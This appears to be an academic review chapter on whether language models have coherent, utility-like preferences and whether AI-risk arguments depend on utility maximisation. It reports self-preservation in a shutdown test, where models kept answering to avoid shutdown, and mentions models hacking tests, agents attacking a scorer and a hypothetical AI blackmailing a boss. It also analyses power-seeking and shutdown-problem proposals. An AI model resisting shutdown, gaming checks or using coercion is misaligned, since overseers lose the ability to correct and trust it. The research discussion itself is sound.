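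Von Neumann and Morgenstern derived utilities from preferences between lotteries. Thurstonian utilities depend on how often the agent changes its answer and need not involve lotteries, so whether they predict choices under uncertainty has to be tested separately. Mazeika and colleagues did this by fitting a utility to a lottery, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, and comparing it with the average utility of the prizes. The two figures were closer in more capable models, which is evidence that these models come nearer to expected utility theory. However, a small average error could still hide violations in particular cases, such as the choices Allais described.

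Mazeika and colleagues also claim that preferences become more coherent as models grow. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle. A model that answered at random would produce cycles in 25% of triples, because two of the eight possible sets of answers to three comparisons are cyclic. In larger models, the fitted utilities also predicted more of the answers left out of the fitting.

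Some of these utilities imply disturbing trades. Mazeika and colleagues asked GPT-4o about different numbers of lives in different countries and calculated that it would give up roughly ten American lives to save one Japanese life. They add that the model may deny this preference when asked directly. It isn't obvious why the pattern in many small choices should count as the model's real preference and the denial should not.

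Another of their results complicates the claim about coherence. They had models choose between $1,000 now and other sums later, and found that more capable models came closer to hyperbolic discounting, in which value falls steeply at first and then more slowly. Suppose an agent divides every sum by 1 plus the number of months it has to wait. It prefers $100 now to $150 in a month, because the later sum is worth only $75 to it. But it prefers $150 in thirteen months to $100 in twelve, because the first is worth about $10.70 to it and the second about $7.70. A year later, it will want to reverse that decision. A utility function fits its preferences on any one day, but it may pay to change plans it made earlier.

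### Does a model that always picks "A" have a preference?

When GPT-4o has to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answers "A" whichever option comes first. It chooses $10,000 over the car in either order, and the car over $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues infer that GPT-4o is indifferent between $3,000 and the car, and picks "A" because the prompt has no option for saying so. In support, they found that treating such answers as a 50–50 split gave utilities that better predicted held-out answers across a wide range of models.

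Their explanation fits the example, but GPT-4o may instead have a gap in its preferences, like the woman with the Fabergé egg and the wedding album. If GPT-4o is indifferent between $3,000 and the car, it should take $3,001 over the car, whereas if it has a gap, it may go on answering "A". Raising the sum to $10,000 could end either indifference or a gap, so the example can't distinguish them. Mazeika and colleagues treat a model's decisiveness as a sign of completeness, but a model that can answer only "A" or "B" has no way to say that it can't compare the options.

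Whether coherence appears to grow with capability also depends on how a study handles order effects. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between Quora questions and, separately, between professional tasks. On the Quora questions, more capable models had fewer preference cycles, with a correlation of −0.67. But a model can produce cycles by favouring the option in a particular position. If it always picks the first option, and sees A before B, B before C, and C before A, it will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A.

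Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis without the models that had a strong position bias. The correlation for the Quora questions weakened to −0.60, and the rank correlation was no longer statistically significant. For the professional tasks, the correlation was only −0.25, which could easily be due to chance. Part of the apparent growth in coherence may come from weaker models' tendency to favour one position.

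Wang and colleagues still prefer the results that include every model, because a cycle is incoherent whatever causes it. Mazeika and colleagues instead average out position bias. The right choice depends on what we want to know. A trader who controls the order of the options might exploit position bias, so anyone worried about money pumps should count it. To find out whether a model favours the car over the money, we should average it out.

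### Choosing a task and then doing it

It isn't clear what it means for a language model to prefer receiving a kayak, since it can't use one. Wang and colleagues gave their models choices with a more direct consequence. The model names a question or task on the first line and then has to answer that question or start that task.

In one experiment, models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, such as converting 20 temperatures or 40. For the same length of output, they usually chose the shorter version more often when the task was tedious than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. This difference was larger in more capable models. In the experiment with questions, nearly every model preferred questions designed to prompt the kind of writing models produce when they can write about anything, mostly contemplative essays. They avoided questions to which an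 honest answer would be unwelcome. Models would typically choose the preferred kinds of question over the least preferred about 97% of the time.

These experiments test whether models have stable dispositions to choose some activities over others. Wang and colleagues use "preference" in this behavioural sense and take no position on whether models experience anything. Their results could help a developer predict which jobs a model will pick from a list. The results are weaker evidence that tedium is unpleasant for a model, since a tedious task is bad for the model only if doing it matters to the model. The features that seem to drive the choices may also be proxies for others, because language models labelled the questions and agreed only moderately on the labels.

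Wang and colleagues suspect that nobody deliberately trained the models to have many of these preferences, since companies want models to do tedious work. But the researchers couldn't test versions of the models from before assistant training, so they can't tell at which stage the preferences arose.

They also mention two studies from 2026. Yamin and colleagues compared models' stated and revealed preferences and found only moderate internal coherence. Buchanan and Foster found that all the models they tested avoided risk in economic choices, but to very different degrees.

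### Improving an outcome step by step

A utility function could predict a model's choices among 500 familiar outcomes without capturing why the model prefers some to others. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) tests whether preferences extend to new versions of an outcome. A model that prefers A to B should normally also prefer an improved version of A to B.

They took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and had Claude Opus 4.6 turn each into a seven-step ladder by writing three worse and three better versions, weakening or strengthening one feature. For example, a ladder about a medical treatment might run from slight relief to a complete cure. After checking the ladders, they kept 100. They compared every step of each ladder with the same 30 statements, repeating each comparison 20 times. Each pairing of a ladder with a statement gives a curve of seven win rates,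 so each model has 3,000 curves. A curve passes if the win rate never falls as the outcome improves.

The table shows the share of curves that passed for each of three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, with and without reasoning (text in which the model works through a question before answering).

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
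| GPT-5.4 Standard (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning helped at every size, but the largest model was less coherent than Mini in both columns. Llama 3.1 8B, a much less capable model, scored 60.0% without reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that coherence doesn't simply grow with scale. They caution that companies often train small models on the output of larger ones, which makes the effect of size hard to isolate. Reasoning lowered the score of another model they tested, GLM-4.5 Hybrid, from 79.5% to 70.7%.

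These results conflict with the low rate of cycles less than they seem to. A curve fails the test if the win rate falls at any of six places. If each place had an independent 5% chance of a fall, about 74% of curves (0.95⁶) would pass, which is Mini's score with reasoning. A single changed answer out of 20 can also make a curve fail. Ajayi and colleagues recognise that the test is strict, and report that most curves rise overall. On average, the closest curve that never falls accounts for about 93% of the variation in win rates.

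The test is also lenient because a flat curve passes. A model that always answered "A" would have a win rate of exactly 50% at every step and get a perfect score. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest score, 80.1%, but its average win rate hardly changed between steps. In all three GPT-5.4 models, reasoning reduced the share of curves with a statistically significant trend, for example from 86.1% to 76.8% in Nano. Some flat curves are sensible, since no improvement to a kayak should make it better than saving a child. But part of the gain from reasoning may come from models responding less to the steps.

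Another worry is that GPT-5.5, a different language model that checked which version of each outcome was better, may have been wrong. If so, a model could have a good reason to choose a supposedly better version less often. However, when the tested models compared two steps of a ladder directly, they chose the higher one about 97% of the time, so their answers to the 30 statements often conflict with their own rankings as well as with GPT-5.5's. Ajayi and colleagues acknowledge that models may find some neighbouring steps hard to tell apart.

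They found the lowest scores for outcomes about personal freedom and religion, and the highest for life and species. They suggest that models reproduce disagreements in their training text. This is plausible, but religion had only one ladder, personal freedom had three, and life and species had four.

### Working for a preferred outcome

People usually work harder for something they want. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether language models do too. They fitted Thurstonian utility functions to seven models' choices in four areas: policies, and lives saved across religions, nationalities and animal species. The functions predicted choices left out of the fitting with an average accuracy of 0.944, so they passed the kind of test that Mazeika and colleagues use.

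Each model then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's text won. Each model wrote two versions of each text, one for an outcome from the top third of its own ranking and one for an outcome from the bottom third. Three other language models judged which version was better without being told which outcome went with each.

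Zhou and Ackerman ran three more comparisons to check that the models could change the quality of their writing and that the judges would notice.

| Text whose win rate is given | Text it competed against | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Written for a preferred outcome | Written for a less preferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Written after an instruction to try hard | Written without that instruction | 76.8% |
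| Written as a "world-class" writer or translator | Written as a "skilled" one | 61.2% |
| Written for a harmful outcome | Written with no outcome on offer | 40.5% |

The 95% interval for preferred outcomes runs from 48.7% to 53.6%, so there is no reliable evidence that they improved the writing. Wider gaps in utility didn't have larger effects. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 human lives led to no better writing than a competition with nothing at stake. Letting the models reason before writing their essays didn't help either.

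The models weren't doing their best, even when they wrote for preferred outcomes. Those texts were no better than the ordinary texts in the test of effort, and telling the models to try hard produced clearly better texts than the ordinary ones. These results count against one possible defence of the fitted utilities, that an expected utility maximiser might write equally well for both outcomes. The reasoning behind that defence is that, if effort has no downside, a maximiser should do its best whenever winning would bring about something it wants even slightly.

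A stronger objection is that the models may not have believed the sponsor was real. A model that thinks the competition is fictional has no reason to expect a better essay to save anyone, whatever outcome it prefers. The effect of harmful outcomes shows that models respond to some extent to the consequences a prompt describes, but not that they believe those consequences are real. Developers train models to avoid helping with harm, and this training could affect their writing even when the scenario is obviously fictional. The result is therefore evidence against the claim that a preferred outcome automatically motivates a model, but it does not settle whether such an outcome would motivate a model that had good reason to think it was real.

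Zhou and Ackerman report that Slama and colleagues (2026) found a similar split: models' preferences matched their advice about donations and the requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they did tasks. Some of Mazeika and colleagues' results also fit this pattern. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Fitted utilities seem to predict what a model chooses or recommends better than they predict how hard it works.

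### Points against shutdown

Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, tested whether models weigh consequences for themselves against another goal. In their game, a model picks 1, 2 or 3 and receives that many points, and the prompt tells it to maximise its points. But picking 3 also has a consequence that the model might try to avoid, such as shutdown, deletion or a loss of computing power, with a severity from 0 to 10. In another version, the model gets free time if it picks 2.

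Suppose a model values each point at 1 and each level of shutdown severity at −0.2. Picking 3 points is then worth 3 − 0.2 × severity, while picking 2 points is worth 2. The model should pick 3 points when the severity is below 5 and 2 points when it is above 5. If the model switches back and forth as the severity rises, no fixed exchange rate between points and shutdown explains its choices.

Mikaelson and colleagues tested eight models with six kinds of consequence, for a total of 48 combinations, and ran each prompt 50 times at every level of severity. Choices varied with severity in 23 combinations, by a statistically significant amount. They count only 5 combinations as coherent trade-offs and detected no trade-off in 26. They also report unstable switching in 45.8% of the combinations.

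Unlike unstable switching, the lack of a trade-off isn't evidence against a consistent exchange rate. A model that always picks 3 has followed the prompt, and its choices fit a utility function that values only points. It may also not believe that a number game will lead to its deletion. The 26 combinations therefore give no sign that the models care about these consequences, but they don't show that the models' preferences are incoherent.

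In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025) gave models a letter-reading task in which some actions earned more coins than others. Models sometimes passed up the option that earned more, often after reading challenging material such as criticism. Tagliabue and Dung concede that in some cases models might have been choosing between larger and smaller numbers of coins, without weighing money against the content of the letters. They reply that if this explained everything, all the models should have maximised their coins in all conditions.

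### Whose preferences are they?

Mazeika and colleagues found that the fitted utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini changed little when they translated the prompts into other languages, added typing errors, relabelled the options or put the questions after long passages about software. Changing a model's role had a much larger effect. They gave Llama 3.3 70B the roles of different politicians, with prompts such as "You are Joe Biden", and fitted a separate utility function to each role. The utilities for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, and those for Sanders and Donald Trump at only 0.13.

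The same network can therefore produce answers that fit very different utility functions. It may still have preferences of its own, just as an actor who plays Macbeth has preferences that differ from Macbeth's. But we can tell the actor from the role because he has a life outside the theatre. A language model's usual character, the helpful assistant, is also a product of training, and some researchers regard it as one of the many roles that the network learned from text. On that view, the utilities that researchers fit without assigning a role belong to the assistant, and it is less clear that the network itself has any.

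Evidence from inside the network could help settle this. Mazeika and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple formula, to predict an outcome's utility from the network's internal activity while it processed that outcome. The probe was more accurate in larger models, where it came close to matching the utilities fitted directly to the answers. This gives the mentalist reading some support, because the network contains information about how it will rank outcomes, but it doesn't show that the network uses this information to choose. To show that, researchers would have to change the activity and see whether the choices change too, as Anthropic's researchers did when they suppressed a model's representation of its grader.

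Training can also replace a model's preferences. Mazeika and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to give the answers that a simulated assembly of American citizens had voted for. On new questions, its agreement with the assembly rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. The model still named its highest-utility option in 30.0% of open questions, compared with 36.6% before the training. A developer who retrains a model or gives it a new role therefore can't assume the old utilities still apply, and has to measure its preferences again.

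## Does the case for worrying about AI depend on utility maximisation?

One influential argument that advanced AI systems could be dangerous starts from utility theory:

1. Sufficiently capable AI systems will maximise expected utility.
2. For most utility functions, gaining resources and avoiding shutdown increase expected utility.
3. So sufficiently capable AI systems will tend to gain resources and avoid shutdown.

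Step 2 is a version of instrumental convergence, the idea that the same means are useful for many different ends. For example, an agent needs to stay switched on whether its goal is to fetch coffee or make paperclips. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025) adds two premises needed to conclude that AI poses a catastrophic danger. The first is that developers can't be confident, before they release a system, that they have trained these tendencies out of it. The second is that a power-seeking system with superhuman abilities would be a catastrophic danger to humanity.

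If step 1 means only that an agent's behaviour maximises some utility function, it is trivially true of any agent, even a robot that always lets people switch it off, so it doesn't imply anything about resisting shutdown. If step 1 means something more substantial, money pumps don't establish it, because an agent with gaps in its preferences can avoid them. The inference to step 3 has a separate weakness, which is that it moves from what would serve most possible goals to what actual AI systems will do, even though engineers don't pick goals at random.

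Elliott Thornley, a leading critic of step 1, considers coherence arguments a moderately important part of the basic case for existential risk from AI. If he is right, refuting them would weaken the case but not defeat it.

### Far-reaching goals without a utility function

People who worry about AI can reply that their argument doesn't depend on step 1. Any agent that pursues a far-reaching goal fairly consistently has a reason to keep running and gather resources, whether or not its preferences are complete. For example, people who make the choices Allais described still save money and look before crossing the road.

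Suppose an AI system runs an aid programme and can't rank gains in health against gains in schooling. We can represent its preferences with two utility functions, one for each. If it stays on, it can score 10 on health and 2 on schooling, or the reverse. If someone switches it off, it scores 0 on both. Staying on scores higher on both functions, so the system prefers to stay on even though it can't rank health against schooling.

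I think this reply succeeds, but it replaces step 1 with the claim that AI systems will have far-reaching goals. That claim needs its own defence, as Shah argued. A system whose only goal is to answer the current question gains little from staying switched on afterwards.

### When power is worth having

Tarsney tests step 2 by asking what we could predict about an expected utility maximiser if we knew nothing about its goals. He assumes the agent maximises expected utility, though he is sceptical of coherence arguments. He imagines drawing its utility function at random, in a way that favours no outcome in advance, rules out no utility function, and gives the agent some preference. He measures the agent's power by the range of lotteries it can bring about.

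Suppose the agent can go to a café that serves coffee and tea or to one that serves only coffee. If it prefers tea, it goes to the first café. If it prefers coffee, either will do, so it picks one at random. If the two preferences are equally likely, it chooses the café with more options three times in four. Similarly, survival usually leaves an agent with at least as many options as destruction, because a surviving agent could usually get the same result as a destroyed one by choosing to do nothing. Some resources, such as money or computing power, may help with nearly any goal. If a resource expands the agent's options in every direction, the agent will almost certainly want it, and will accept a small enough risk to get it.

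But most real choices open some options and close others. In a case with four possible outcomes, a veto lets the agent rule out one and get each of the others with probability 1/3. A boost lets it raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others. The table gives the agent's expected utility.

| Agent | Veto | Boost |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: one outcome is worth 0, the others 1 | 1 | 5/6 |
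| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1, the others 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The easily pleased agent wants the veto, and the other wants the boost. Tarsney proves that no ranking of positions by power can both compare every pair and predict which position a random agent is more likely to choose. To predict whether an agent will choose the veto or the boost, we need to know how its goals arise, and in particular whether that process tends to produce easily pleased agents.

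The problem matters less for an agent that has a good chance of near-absolute power, because the ability to bring about almost any outcome is useful for almost any goal. If AI systems instead operate in a world where nobody can hope for such power, and where seeking it is risky, instrumental convergence may be little help in predicting what they will do. Power also needn't come at anyone's expense. Tarsney imagines friends who would each accept any pizza topping another suggested, which gives all of them absolute power over the pizza.

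In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried to explain how a trained agent's goals arise. Roughly, they assume that the agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that would have produced the best behaviour in training. Suppose a robot in an unfamiliar building can either switch itself off, which gives a reward once, or enter any of nine rooms, which give a reward on every visit. If all the rewards are positive and later rewards count almost as much as immediate ones, switching off can be best only if its reward is higher than every room's. If every arrangement of the ten rewards is equally likely, switching off is best at most one time in ten.

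In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad objects that training does constrain behaviour in new situations. Someone who has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes is unlikely to steal an unattended albino snake, however many other things she could do with it. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes a related objection to earlier theorems by Alex Turner and colleagues. It argues that what an agent would do under most rearrangements of its values tells us little about what it will do.

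The program that ran past the coin suggests that the truth lies between these views. It learned a different goal from the one its designers wanted, but that goal wasn't a random draw from all those that fitted its training. Thorstad also points out that an agent may have several goals, and that an existential catastrophe would frustrate many of them. An agent that wants to make paperclips and also cares about people has a reason to stay switched on, but a stronger reason to stop if continuing would kill everyone.

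### Heylighen's case against AI drives

Heylighen thinks people who fear power-seeking AI are projecting the history of living things onto machines. Animals have to maintain themselves, and natural selection favoured those that competed successfully for food and status. A language model does not maintain itself, and it stops if its electricity fails. Developers and users select AI systems for usefulness, which in his view makes them submissive, and even sycophantic, rather than domineering.

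Heylighen also rejects the orthogonality thesis, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's claim that an agent at any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal. He argues that language models absorb human values from the same texts that teach them facts. If someone asks a model to design a system that makes as many paperclips as possible, he says, it won't suggest human flesh as a raw material, because nothing in its training makes that a plausible next step.

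Finally, Heylighen argues that no agent could compute a realistic utility function. With about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, a chess game can go in roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸ ways, and the real world offers far more possibilities. An agent can't examine every consequence of its actions, so it needs some way to tell which ones are relevant. This is known as the frame problem. Heylighen says that animals use their values to tell what is relevant, and that language models use the human values they have learned.

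Heylighen's claim about drives is plausible, but an agent doesn't need a drive of its own to act for a goal that someone gave it. A chess program defends its king without having anything at stake. Heylighen accepts that AI systems can form goals subordinate to a user's request, and staying switched on until the job is finished could be one of them.

Thorstad describes a test by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues that fits this explanation. They gave thirteen leading models of an earlier generation a list of maths problems, then warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. The three most capable models avoided the shutdown and kept answering in 88–95% of runs. When the prompt told them to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three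 leading models by also explaining how to comply. The models seem to have been trying to finish their task rather than to survive. Thorstad adds that nobody could have been harmed in this test, so it is weak evidence about what models would do in a catastrophe.

Selection for usefulness doesn't rule out harmful means, because people often see only the result. Heylighen himself imagines a system that tries to save its user's job by blackmailing the user's boss, though he expects developers to be able to train systems out of obvious wrongs like this. The attack on Hugging Face is evidence that agents built to be useful can still choose harmful means, though not that they have a drive for dominance, since they seem to have focused mainly on the scorer.

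The impossibility of exact maximisation matters less than Heylighen suggests. Chess programs can't examine 10⁸⁸ games either, yet they beat the best human players by searching some lines of play and estimating how good the resulting positions are. An approximate maximiser could learn that money usually helps without working out everything it might buy. It would also only have to deal with the obstacles it meets, though Heylighen is right that no agent could list and remove every possible obstacle to its goal.

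His better reply is that a language model's shortcuts come from human writing and so carry human values. This probably makes monstrous plans rarer, but it is less reassuring about shortcuts that a model learns later by trial and error, as models did when they learned to hack their tests.

Heylighen accepts that some AI could be dangerous. If agents could copy themselves with variations, selection might come to favour copying over usefulness, and the agents could end up competing with people for electricity.

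### Using gaps to allow shutdown

Thornley wants to use incomplete preferences to address the shutdown problem, which Thornley defines as designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to cause the button to be pressed or prevent it from being pressed, and otherwise pursues its goals competently.

Complete preferences make it hard to design a shutdownable agent. Suppose a can-collecting robot prefers six cans to five. If it is indifferent between shutdown and five cans, it prefers six cans to shutdown, so it may try to prevent shutdown when six are available. If it is indifferent between shutdown and six cans, it prefers shutdown to five, so it may try to get itself switched off when only five are available. In comments posted as EJT, Thornley argues that earlier researchers failed to design a shutdownable agent because they considered only complete preferences.

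He proposes training agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length. Suppose the robot runs for a day if someone presses the button and for a week if nobody does. If it blocks the button, it gives up one can, and the probability of a press falls from 50% to 10%.

| Action | Cans if pressed | Cans if not pressed | Expected cans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 5 | 50 | 27.5 |
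| Block the button | 4 | 49 | 44.5 |

A robot that maximises the expected number of cans blocks its shutdown button. Thornley's robot has no preference between running for a day and running for a week, however many cans each yields. Given some further conditions on how it chooses, it compares its actions separately for each length of run, finds that blocking the button loses a can in both cases, and leaves the button alone. The aid programme's lack of preference between health and schooling didn't have this effect, because the system still preferred staying on to being off.

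Thorstad reports that Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained simple agents this way in small grid worlds. The agents learned to choose almost evenly between the available lengths and collect nearly as many coins as they could for each one.

The main objection is that such an agent will fill the gaps in its preferences. *Why Not Subagents?* was partly a response to Thornley's proposal. If we treat the robot as a committee, one member cares about runs where someone presses the button and the other about runs where nobody does. They could agree to get the button pressed when the first has much to gain, and to block it when the second does. Each would do better on average, but the robot would be manipulating its button.

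Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* defends the proposal, but Wentworth answered that an agent could avoid sure losses and still resist shutdown, because the acceptable plan it commits to might include blocking the button. Thornley would exclude such plans by training the agent never to give anything up to change how long it runs. That works if the robot judges each decision separately, as in the table, but it is less clear that it works if the robot plans across many days at once, because the committee's bargain then improves the average result for both lengths.

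Thorstad objects that indifference to length makes an agent less useful. In one of his examples, an agent can extend a short game and collect an extra coin. An ordinary agent always extends it, but Thornley's does so only about half the time, even if the longer game contains a thousand more coins. If running out of charge counted as being shut down, the can-collecting robot would have no reason to recharge.

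Thorstad prefers agents that treat a request to stop as evidence. Suppose an agent values continuing at 10 if all goes well and −1,000 if it causes a disaster, and puts the risk of disaster at 0.1%. Continuing has an expected value of about 9. If a request to stop raises the agent's estimate of the risk to 5%, the expected value falls to −40.5, so it prefers to stop. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also models shutdown as communication, with a person telling a robot both what she prefers and whether she wants it off. An agent can treat requests as evidence without having any gaps in its preferences, but it will stop only if it cares about the disasters people care about. Thornley designed his proposal for agents that may not care about those disasters.

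### What to specify instead of a utility function

To predict whether an AI system will gather resources or resist shutdown, a modeller should specify:

- what the system is trying to bring about, and how far this extends beyond its current task;
- how it came to have that goal, and what that suggests about situations unlike its training;
- how it chooses between options that it doesn't rank;
- which means it avoids even when they would work, and how it responds to a request to stop;
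- what it could gain by seeking power, how likely it is to succeed, and what it would lose by failing.

Suppose one system has to book a flight and another has to raise a company's profits for as long as it runs. Switching off the first after the booking doesn't affect its task, but switching off the second at any point prevents it from raising future profits. The second could also use more money and computing power while it runs. It may still shut down at once if it has learned to put a manager's request to stop above its task, but if it has learned only that unfinished work earns no reward, it may look for a way to keep going.
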